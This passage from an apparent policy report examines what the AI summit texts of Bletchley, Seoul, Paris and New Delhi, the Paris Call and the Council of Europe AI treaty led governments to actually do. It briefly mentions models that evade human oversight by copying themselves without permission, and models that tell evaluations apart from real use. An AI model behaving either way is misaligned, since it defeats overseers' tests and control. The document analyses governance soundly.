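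The Chair's Summary also covers eight more ambitious ideas, such as turning voluntary commitments into law and presuming a model dangerous until someone proves it safe. Participants agreed only to discuss them again. A host can record such ideas in a summary without asking 28 governments to accept them. Britain's own AI minister said the government planned no AI legislation in the coming session of Parliament, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023).

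### From a chair's statement to the International AI Safety Report

The clearest result of the summit is the report, now called the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio's team published an interim version in time for the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the full first edition in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. The UK met its deadline with the full edition if the "next" summit was Paris, but with only the interim version if it was Seoul, which British officials had described as a small virtual meeting.

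The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026, shortly before a summit in New Delhi. According to the blog dearhueman (2026), the team had published two interim updates in late 2025. The second edition leaves out subjects the first covered, such as bias and copyright, to concentrate on new risks from the most capable systems. Otherwise it closely follows the plan of November 2023. Bengio is still the chair, and the writers summarise existing research and make no specific policy recommendations. Nine of the fourteen people in the secretariat work at the British institute and the other five at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

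Bengio and colleagues trace the International AI Safety Report series to a "mandate by world leaders" at Bletchley. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the UK government commissioned it. Both accounts are accurate, but they lead to different views of how much the chair's statement mattered.

The UK would probably have paid for a report without any agreement. On 26 October, six days before the Declaration, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said he would propose a "truly global expert panel" to publish a "State of AI Science report" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He modelled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. But he could not by himself make other governments nominate people to the panel.

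The chair's statement, or at least the summit, most likely affected participation in the International AI Safety Report. The advisory panel for the 2026 edition has nominees from 29 countries: Mexico, New Zealand and 27 of the 28 countries that endorsed the Declaration in 2023. The exception is the United States, which Bengio confirmed had declined to back the new edition. Participation by 27 of 28 countries after more than two years is high for any of the AI texts, but taking part is easy. Panel members give technical feedback and endorse no policy, and the writers have full discretion over the content. IPCC membership demands more of governments because they approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

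All this fulfils a promise to write a report. It is harder to find out whether any ministry decided something differently after reading it. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, which shows that they engaged with the report but not that it changed their decisions.

### The safety institutes came before the Declaration

The dates do not support crediting the Bletchley Declaration with the first two government institutes for AI safety, though observers often credit the summit with them. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists them among the summit's major tangible outcomes. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) describes the growth of such institutes as the most concrete result of the process that began at the summit.

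The British institute grew out of a taskforce that Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. The taskforce was originally meant as much to promote AI as to make it safe. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that the government shifted it towards safety that summer and appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead it. Sunak announced the institute in his speech of 26 October. *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (UK government, 2023), the press release that accompanied the Declaration, presented the agreement on scientific cooperation as building on his announcement the week before.

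Under the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would also receive funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, if it could show that it still needed the money. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff.

The American institute is harder to judge because the Biden administration announced it on the day governments adopted the Declaration. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (US Department of Commerce, 2023) links it to the executive order on AI that Biden had signed two days earlier. Commerce Secretary Raimondo told the delegates that its purpose was "to fulfill priorities of the Executive Order" (*Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023). A British official told Bloomberg that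 Washington had informed London of the plan months before and had timed the announcement for the summit. British officials had a motive to say this because the announcement had taken attention away from Sunak's own institute. Still, it is hardly plausible that the Commerce Department designed a new body in the hours after the Declaration.

The Declaration therefore caused neither decision, though the summit itself may have contributed. Sunak had announced in June that he would host it, which gave officials in both capitals five months to prepare something to present. Companies also responded to the date. The British government told the UK Parliament a week after the summit that it had encouraged AI developers to publish their safety policies beforehand, and seven did so on 27 October. This is the pattern to expect if the meeting matters more than the text it produces.

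The texts are more likely to have influenced the institutes that came later. By Brookings' count in 2024, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea had followed the UK and the United States in setting one up. All seven were among the ten countries in the session on testing. The other three, Germany, Italy and Australia, were not on Brookings' list, nor were any of the eighteen countries that endorsed only the Declaration. This could suggest that the testing statement had an effect, but the UK had invited the countries most likely to set up an institute, those with strong AI research and money to spend on it, so the statement may have had no effect of its own.

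### Who got access to the models

In practice, the testing statement is mainly about access to unreleased models, which also began before the summit. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) reported in June that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the UK "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. At Bletchley, companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon joined them. According to the Chair's Summary, companies promised to work with the British institute so that it could test models before release. The institute's founding paper was more cautious, stating that the companies had promised the taskforce priority access and that the government "will seek" the same for the institute.

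Three kinds of agreement followed. The British and American institutes signed one in April 2024. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes it as covering joint tests and shared access to models. Later that year the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (UK government, 2025), and Anthropic promised to keep working with it on evaluations.

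Part of this goes back to a minister's speech rather than the chair's statement. At the signing in April, Raimondo, in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, called the agreement between the two institutes "the culmination" of a commitment she had made at Bletchley. In her speech there on 1 November, a day before the testing statement came out, she had said, "We also commit to establishing a formal partnership". A minister's speech is less formal than any chair's text, but hers contained the most exact promise that an American official made at the summit, while in the statement governments would only "plan to collaborate". Her department kept the promise within five months.

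There is some evidence that companies do give the UK AI Security Institute access to their models. The institute says its work includes testing leading systems before their public release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2024 that when his company gives the institute access to its model, the staff are "just instantly running large-scale tests". Ritchie and colleagues quote him to support their view that the institute quickly impressed people in the industry. But Anthropic is one of the most willing participants, and neither the chair's statement nor the institute's founding paper requires anyone to publish which models the institute has tested or which companies have refused. Without that information, nobody can calculate a compliance rate.

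Access also does not give the institute power over releases. Under its founding paper, it is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for companies' release decisions. Bengio and colleagues add that pre-release tests have become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use. A company could therefore keep its promise and still release a model whose dangerous abilities the tests had missed.

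Both institutes continued after the governments that founded them left office. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and kept the British institute. Donald Trump's administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Vice President Announces AI Initiatives* (2023).

### The one dated line in the Declaration

The Declaration's own result is the series of summits. In it, the governments looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they met in Seoul that May. The Declaration does not name the hosts, but the British government announced in a press release the same day that South Korea had agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months and France an in-person one a year after Bletchley. The Seoul summit was about three weeks late, and the Paris summit, in February 2025, was about three months late.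 India hosted the next one in February 2026.

The Declaration's joint call for more summits probably made it easier for later hosts to invite everyone back. But South Korea and France had already agreed to host when it came out, so its line about meeting again in 2024 mostly recorded an existing plan. The list of endorsers has changed only once since then, when New Zealand joined in October 2024.

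It is harder to link any later policy to the Declaration's promise of "risk-based policies". The EU was already negotiating its AI Act, and Biden had already signed his executive order on AI. Sunak had said the week before that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models but had not introduced them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. All of these governments could claim to be keeping the promise.

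### Precise wording or a host that had decided to pay

More visible action followed the chair's statements than the Declaration, although the statements had less formal agreement behind them. They may have worked better because they were more precise, naming a chair, a secretariat and a deadline for the report. Alternatively, the UK may have already decided to take and fund these steps, and would have done so under any kind of text. The table shows who had to act on each promise and whether they had planned to do so before the Declaration.

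| Promise | Where it appeared | Who had to act | Already planned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a science report before the next summit | Chair's statement | UK | Yes, announced on 26 October |
| Prepare tests for models due in 2024 | Chair's statement | UK | Yes, the taskforce had begun |
| Form a US–UK partnership on testing | Minister's speech | US and UK | Probably, since both institutes were planned |
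| Meet again in 2024 | Declaration | Next host | Yes, South Korea had agreed |
| Invest in public testing capacity | Chair's statement | Ten countries and the EU | UK and US only, as far as the record shows |
| Build risk-based policies | Declaration | All endorsers | In several cases |

Every precise promise at Bletchley came from a government that had volunteered to make it. The UK, for example, could name a chair and a deadline because it had already made its decisions. We therefore can't tell from the summit whether precise wording influenced what governments did later or only reflected what they had already decided. Comparing verbs in a G7 communiqué has the same problem, because strong wording may reflect an existing budget.

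The chair's statement promised a single report, but the UK went on to support a second edition and has kept the secretariat running. Precise wording can't explain this extra work, so the evidence here favours the host's funding as the explanation. The early access promises and the taskforce's budget also support this.

Precision may still have helped slightly. When Labour took office in July 2024, it inherited a report with a well-known chair, a published interim version and a summit deadline. Dropping it would have been much more noticeable than letting a general promise to support research lapse.

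The form probably mattered too, though indirectly. The UK could write Bengio's name and its own institute into a chair's statement without negotiating every line with 28 other parties. It could also hold the session on testing without China, which would have been awkward with a declaration open to everyone at the summit. A declaration that set the same tasks, funded by the same government, might have worked as well but would have been harder to agree on in two days.

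### What a joint Chinese and American endorsement is worth

Some observers value the Declaration mainly because China and the United States both endorsed it. Ritchie and colleagues call this a landmark, the first time that all the leading AI nations had signed a joint commitment on global AI risk. Hawks in Sunak's party had opposed inviting China, although his team thought an agreement without it would mean far less, and nobody was sure that Beijing would accept.

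In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues argue that the summits fill a gap that other bodies can't. China does not regard the G7 or the OECD as legitimate places to settle global rules. Apart from the UN, they write, the summit series is the only international forum on AI where China considers itself a founding member. Both papers come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, and share a co-author, Markus Anderljung, so they are closer to one opinion than two. Bloomberg's reporters also described American, British, European and Chinese representatives appearing on stage together as a diplomatic coup.

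On this view, the Declaration had to be vague for both governments to join it, and having both was worth the vagueness. The form matters here because a declaration puts China's endorsement on record under its own name, and other governments can quote it back to China. In a chair's summary, the UK could only have reported that China seemed to agree.

An endorsement shows that a government accepted a text, but neither China nor the United States had to change anything to give one. China endorsed the Bletchley text, stayed out of the Seoul one, and still had a nominee on the report's panel in 2026, which is modest evidence of lasting interest. The United States endorsed the Declaration by name, and the chair's statement listed it among the report's supporters. It dropped its support for the report after the change of president, and neither text gave the other governments any way to object.

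## Seoul, Paris and New Delhi: what later summit texts kept

Bletchley was the first in a series of summits. Governments adopted further texts at Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. In November 2026 France brought leaders and companies together for a separate text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. States endorsed all of these by name, and none is a treaty. Comparing them therefore shows how much can vary under the same legal form, including which promises drafters carry over and who signs. The comparison can't show what binding form would have added.

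### Three texts from Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration and an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer Ministerial Statement. All three appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

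The ten countries were the same ten that had joined the closed session on testing at Bletchley. Their annex, which the UK also published separately as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), acknowledged the British chair's statement from that session. The chair's statement, which the UK had issued on its own authority, thus became the starting point for a text that eleven parties adopted in their own names.

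The promise became only slightly firmer at Seoul. At Bletchley, governments said they "will plan to" share test results. At Seoul, they stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", with no date, budget or secretariat. As after Bletchley, other accounts used stronger verbs. A UK government press release said the agreement had "committed nations to work together to launch" the network, and the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote that the Statement of Intent "establishes" it.

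The Ministerial Statement went furthest beyond Bletchley. Ministers named two severe risks: models that could help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, for example by copying themselves without permission. They also resolved to work on "future evidence-based reports on AI risk", and looked forward to the first full report before the Paris summit. This settled the deadline in the Bletchley chair's statement, which could have been read as either Seoul or Paris. It also gave the second edition of the International AI Safety Report some basis in an agreed text, since the chair's statement had provided for only one report.

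The most ambitious promise ministers made in Seoul concerned thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without precautions. They planned to identify these with companies and researchers, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on possible institutions for governing AI, treats this as a key next step for the summit series. The Paris statement does not mention thresholds, and governments presented no joint proposal there.

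AI companies had promised something similar at the same summit, with the same deadline. Twelve of the twenty companies published safety frameworks, and nine of those frameworks set capability thresholds. Neither promise was binding, so legal force can't explain why the companies did more. The companies' promise was worded more firmly, but their task was also easier, because each company could write its own document while the governments needed 28 parties to agree on one set of limits. It was also easy to name a company that missed the deadline, whereas nobody in particular was responsible for the governments' plan.

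### What Paris and New Delhi dropped

CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the Paris meeting as a shift from focusing only on safety towards adopting AI. The summit statement had "inclusive and sustainable" AI in its title and listed access to AI, jobs and energy use among its priorities.

Signatories of the Paris statement commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wrote that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic English, to note something is to record that it exists without endorsing it. The Seoul Declaration had used the same verb for the companies' pledge. The Paris summit was the deadline for the companies' safety frameworks, but the statement does not list the companies that met it. It also omits the network of institutes and the International AI Safety Report, although the report's first full edition had come out less than two weeks earlier. According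 to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, organisers had moved discussion of the report to a back room.

Signatories of the Paris statement repeated one older promise, to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, both of which UN members had agreed to in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Some participants had already launched most of the other concrete items, such as a platform for public interest AI, so the statement contains few new promises.

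The New Delhi declaration kept even less of the earlier language. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs names no earlier summit and contains neither "safety" nor "risk". It refers to "potential security aspects" that deserve more study. Signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" charters, platforms and playbooks, such as a collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times and "non-binding" three times. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that its officials sent to delegates nine days before the summit, has almost the same text, so the omissions were not a last-minute compromise.

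*From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (Atlantic Council DFRLab, 2026) criticises the lack of specific commitments on safety standards or shared research. It also defends some of this restraint, because earlier summits had not aimed at binding standards either and had concentrated on practical results. That defence is fair on legal force, but the Seoul ministers wrote specific plans into an equally non-binding text.

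### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting of about fifty leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The resulting text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), covers the subjects that the Paris and New Delhi summit texts had dropped. It opens by crediting earlier efforts, including the Hiroshima process and the companies' commitments at Seoul, but names neither the Bletchley Declaration nor any of the texts that governments adopted at Seoul, Paris or New Delhi.

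The Paris Call takes up several of Seoul's ideas. Signatories promised a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of frontier models, with a focus on cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. These overlap heavily with the severe risks ministers listed at Seoul. Signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and recognised that the network of institutes can help make results comparable. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use.

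None of this has a deadline. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak. Stanciuc also notes that it sets no shared risk limits. The Seoul ministers had planned to propose such limits by February 2025.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies as the first signatories, with the statement still open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company. In the French and Dutch copies, signatories want urgent results on "verification" as well as on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the Canadian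 copy leaves out "verification". A treaty, by contrast, has one authentic text and an official who keeps the list of parties.

The text almost certainly creates only a political expectation, because companies signed alongside heads of government and the Dutch government classes it as a diplomatic statement. Its verbs are still unusually strong for a non-binding text. Signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and they never call the document voluntary. After the case of the Doha minutes, that might worry a cautious government lawyer.

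### Who signed

The table covers the summit texts and the Paris Call. The second column counts states only.

| Text | States | China | United States | United Kingdom | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, May 2024 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
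| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 | No | No | Yes | No |

The figure for the Paris statement comes from the list the Prime Minister of Canada published. The New Delhi list grew after the summit. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations on 21 February, and the Indian foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries, including the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

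All six rows describe the same kind of instrument, so legal form can't explain the changes. A change of government can't explain China's record, because the same leadership was in power throughout. China's absence from the leaders' texts at Seoul means little, since it had never belonged to that group of ten. Its absence from the Ministerial Statement matters more, because it had endorsed Bletchley. Brazil and Ireland also endorsed Bletchley but not the Ministerial Statement, while Mexico and New Zealand joined. Ritchie and colleagues note that China did not rule out taking part in future, and it signed in Paris nine months later.

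China has signed texts that were vague, as at Bletchley, or mostly about access and development, as at Paris and New Delhi. It did not join the two that name particular severe risks and call for outside evaluation of models, the Ministerial Statement and the Paris Call. The content of the texts is therefore a plausible explanation for China's choices, though with only six texts, other explanations would fit as well. China also had alternatives. Natorski describes the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in October 2023, and a related group on building AI capacity that has drawn representatives from around 100 states.

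For the United States, a change of government explains more. Donald Trump had been back in office for three weeks when his administration refused to sign in Paris. Natorski attributes the American and British refusals to the mentions of "inclusive and sustainable" AI. According to RUSI, The Times reported that Washington wanted no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final statement left out existential risk but mentioned the other two.

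A year later the same US administration endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention the UN or existential risk and does not use the words "inclusive" or "sustainable". The declaration treats AI's demand for energy as a reason for efficiency. So the American position changed between Seoul and Paris when the government changed, and between Paris and New Delhi when the content of the text changed. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting on the Paris Call, but the United States did not sign.

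Britain had also changed government between Seoul and Paris, when Labour won the July 2024 election. The government said it refused to sign in Paris because the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security well enough. But Labour then endorsed the New Delhi text, which is no clearer on either subject. A wish to align with Washington would better explain both decisions, but it doesn't explain why the UK joined the Paris Call without the United States.

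The New Delhi text is the only one since Bletchley that China, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all endorsed, and its provisions are the least demanding. Raustiala argued that governments accept weaker substance in exchange for binding form. These texts are all non-binding, but governments seem to have weakened the substance to get more signatures.

### From a shared ambition to a network

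Only one of the promises that governments made at Seoul became an organisation, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Officials from the institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after the Statement of Intent. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy signed it but take part only through the EU.

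The Seoul Statement of Intent probably had some effect on the size of the group and when it formed. According to the Atlantic Council, the UK, the United States, Japan and Singapore had all set up institutes before Seoul, the EU had an AI office with a safety unit, and some of the signatories had bilateral agreements. More pairs of institutes would probably have made similar agreements without any summit, but a group of ten is harder to assemble through bilateral agreements and needed a joint decision somewhere.

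The network's most visible work has been joint testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of who controls the infrastructure for testing AI, counts three published exercises:

- a pilot in November 2024 by the American, British and Singaporean institutes
- an exercise in February 2025 on several languages and on cybersecurity
- an exercise in July 2025 on AI agents, without the United States

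The exercises match the Statement of Intent, which listed "the exchange or joint creation of evaluations" among possible steps. They are good evidence of follow-through, at least until the summer of 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no later published exercise as of November 2026, a gap of sixteen months.

The British and American institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in the first half of 2025, and late that year their network did the same, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) compares the British and American changes with those in the summits' titles, which went from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". It finds that each change had an independent cause, but that all of them moved away from checking models for catastrophic risks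 before release.

A new name doesn't prove that the work changed. The British institute says that it still tests leading models before their release, and "measurement and evaluation" fairly describes what the network was already doing. The American absence is more serious. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that US withdrawal from joint testing has left the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". That may be too strong, because institutes can compare methods and results without publishing an exercise, and the governments behind the Paris Call expect the network to help make evaluations comparable. But outsiders can't confirm from the public record that any joint testing is now taking place.

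The network's informality made it easy for the United States to step back. Leaving UNESCO takes formal notice and a wait of more than a year, but the United States needed no formal step to skip a testing exercise.

### What a reference proves

When a later text refers to an earlier one, it shows that the drafters remembered the earlier text and that nobody objected strongly enough to remove the reference. It does not show that any government acted, although diplomats often cite later texts as evidence that an earlier one is working. Governments also sometimes continue work that their latest declaration doesn't mention, so a missing reference doesn't show that the work has stopped.

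| Promise | First made in | Later texts that repeat or mention it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| International report on AI safety | Bletchley chair's statement | Seoul texts | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Network of institutes | Seoul Statement of Intent | Paris Call, under the new name | First meeting in November 2024, last published joint exercise in July 2025 |
| Government proposals on risk thresholds | Seoul Ministerial Statement | None | No joint proposal at the Paris summit |
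| Company safety frameworks | Companies' pledge at Seoul | Seoul Declaration, Paris statement, Paris Call | 12 of 20 companies published one |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Paris statement | First dialogue in July 2026 |

The second edition of the report came out shortly before the New Delhi summit, whose declaration did not mention it. The third joint testing exercise took place five months after the Paris statement, which did not mention the network. DFRLab calls it striking that the New Delhi text does not mention the UN's panel and dialogue, and treats this as a sign that AI governance is fragmenting. The dialogue still met in Geneva less than five months later, because a General Assembly resolution had created it and UN staff were responsible for organising it.

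The work that continued when later texts left it out had a secretariat or staff and a budget. The promise on thresholds had neither, and it is the only one in the table that governments did not carry out and no later text mentions. Later references can still help people hold a government to its word by giving them more to quote. But a text can mention a promise without endorsing it, as when leaders at Seoul and signatories in Paris only noted the companies' commitments.

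Counting references also favours some kinds of promise over others. The Paris Call credits the companies' pledge but not the Ministerial Statement, though its own list of risks is close to the ministers'. The drafters may have borrowed from the ministers without citing them, or reached a similar list independently after two and a half years of research on the same dangers.

### Efforts to track the promises

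Unlike the G7, the AI summits have no research group that scores their promises every year. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, published before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) proposed a small permanent secretariat and meetings of ministers and technical experts between summits, partly "to track progress on prior summit commitments". They thought the series had worked well so far because each meeting gave participants a date to prepare for, as when companies agreed at Seoul to present their frameworks in Paris. Several co-authors had helped organise or advise the summits, so they had reason to think well of the series.

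Governments did not adopt the proposal. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found in an update that the series still relied on informal structures, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat, which limited its long-term effect on policy. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* makes the same criticism of New Delhi, where governments set up no mechanism to track the voluntary commitments they had welcomed. The meetings themselves look secure, with hosts in place through 2028, beginning with Switzerland in 2027.

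Outsiders have done most of the tracking of the promises companies made in Seoul. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, mentions a Seoul Commitment Tracker that civil society researchers released after the February 2025 deadline. METR and Zhang and colleagues, among others, have also tracked the promises.

The widest attempt came from Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and campaign groups. In *Building Momentum*, a post from the week after the New Delhi summit, it promised to track progress on what governments and others had agreed at all four summits, "and exactly where we stand on implementation". In July, Partnership on AI (2026) announced two projects, a Global AI Progress Hub and a yearly report. According to *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026), organisations enter their own actions in the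 hub, and the report is meant to assess independently whether such actions produce real results. Both could be valuable, but they cover responsible AI in general and don't check the summit texts promise by promise. Neither announcement contains findings on what governments did after a summit.

The February post also praises the Delhi Declaration for emphasising transparency, data on how people use AI, and multilingual models, but none of these appears in the declaration. The last two probably come from separate voluntary commitments that AI companies announced at the same summit. If a specialist organisation can mix up the texts within a week, trackers can too, so later claims that a government has or hasn't "implemented New Delhi" need checking against the declaration's wording.

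The wording of the New Delhi Declaration would give a compliance tracker little to measure. Under the Toronto group's coding rules, a commitment needs a verb such as "will" or "pledge" and a checkable outcome. The declaration's signatories "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, and they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". The Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds would have been much easier to score, though the evidence from Paris suggests the score would have been low.

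## The Council of Europe treaty on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has produced the first treaty devoted to AI, a framework convention whose title links AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and governments began to sign it in Vilnius on 5 September. It is not yet in force, so the record only shows how governments respond to a binding text before it takes effect.

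Work on the treaty started in 2019, when a committee began to study whether it was feasible. A successor committee began drafting it in 2022. According to the Council of Europe, all 46 member states took part, along with the EU, eleven other states and 68 people from civil society, universities and companies.

### Two ratifications out of five

A government that has signed the treaty must still ratify it, by depositing a formal document with the Council of Europe, before it can be bound. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, to enter into force (Wahl, 2025, in the criminal law journal eucrim). It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed.

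The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, the EU and 20 states. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified it on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the Council of Europe had recorded no further action on the treaty by late November. In March, Golpayegani and colleagues reported that 18 countries and the EU had signed and none had ratified.

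The treaty has two of the five ratifications it needs, but only one of the three that must come from member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. If three more governments ratified before the end of December, including two from member states, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

The EU's way of joining has made the threshold harder to reach. *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026) concludes that EU law already covers the subject so fully that only the EU should become a party. That rules out separate ratifications by its 27 member states, all of which belong to the Council of Europe, so the three required ratifications have to come from the other 19 members. Fifteen of those have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not.

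| Group | Signatories | Ratified | Is the EU's AI Act due to apply there anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | May 2026 | It already does |
| Members of the European Economic Area | Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway | None | Yes, through their agreement with the EU |
| Candidates for EU membership | Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Ukraine | Bosnia and Herzegovina, October 2026 | Yes, if they join |
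| Other Council of Europe members | Andorra, Armenia, San Marino, Switzerland, United Kingdom | None | No |
| States outside the Council of Europe | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None | No |

The last column matters for measuring the treaty's effect later. If Norway or Montenegro passes an AI law in the next few years, the AI Act will probably be the main reason. The treaty's influence should be easier to see in the last two groups, where no one has ratified it.

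### The American signature

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has very few obligations under it. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The rule is meant for cases such as a state demolishing a building it has agreed to hand over. An ordinary change in AI policy would hardly ever break it. The duty ends once the state makes clear that it doesn't intend to join, which it can do by letter, as the United States did in 2002 when it told the United Nations that it would not join the International Criminal Court.

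Joe Biden's administration signed the AI treaty on the day it opened for signature. The Dutch database shows no notice from Donald Trump's administration disowning the signature, and the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) still counted the United States among the signatories in September. The signature has outlasted Biden's executive order on AI and American support for the International AI Safety Report, and it will soon have outlasted American membership of UNESCO. But leaving a signature in place takes no effort, and ratification, which would probably need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, looks unlikely.

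American conduct still matches parts of the treaty. A Trump White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to assess the impact of their high-impact AI systems before using them. It replaced similar guidance from the Biden years and is unrelated to the treaty, so this is compliance that the treaty did not cause.

### What the treaty requires

Most sentences in the treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature use a binding verb but leave parties latitude in what they must do. For example, each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures to respect seven principles, including human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency and reliability. The treaty's definition of an AI system is almost identical to the OECD's.

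The Council of Europe's own summary makes several of the duties sound firmer than they are. For example, it lists notifying people that they are dealing with an AI system, but Article 15 requires a party only to "seek to ensure" such notice "as appropriate for the context". The summary also mentions bans or moratoria on some uses of AI ("red lines"), but Article 16 requires each party only to assess whether it needs one, so a government that does this and decides against a ban has complied. Article 14 requires remedies for human rights violations only to the extent that a party's other international obligations already require them, so it may add little for parties to the European Convention on Human Rights.

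Some of the treaty's duties go further. Public bodies must document their AI systems that significantly affect human rights, and give people enough information to challenge a decision. People must be able to complain to an authority. Governments must ensure that risks are assessed repeatedly, and must name at least one body to oversee compliance. A state with no rules on AI in public administration would probably have to write some.

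How far these duties extend depends on who uses the system. If a city's welfare office uses software to choose which claimants to investigate for fraud, the treaty fully covers the office and any contractor doing the work on the city's behalf. For private uses, such as a bank screening its customers with the same software, Article 3 lets each party either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks they create. Each party must declare its choice by the time it ratifies, and may change the declaration later.

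A party doesn't have to apply the treaty to an intelligence agency's use of AI, as long as the agency respects international law and democratic institutions. The treaty doesn't cover national defence or most research and development. It mostly doesn't address the subjects that worried ministers at Seoul, such as weapons and models that evade human control.

By 23 October, three signatories had declared how they would treat companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, and the EU will do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" but did not specify any.

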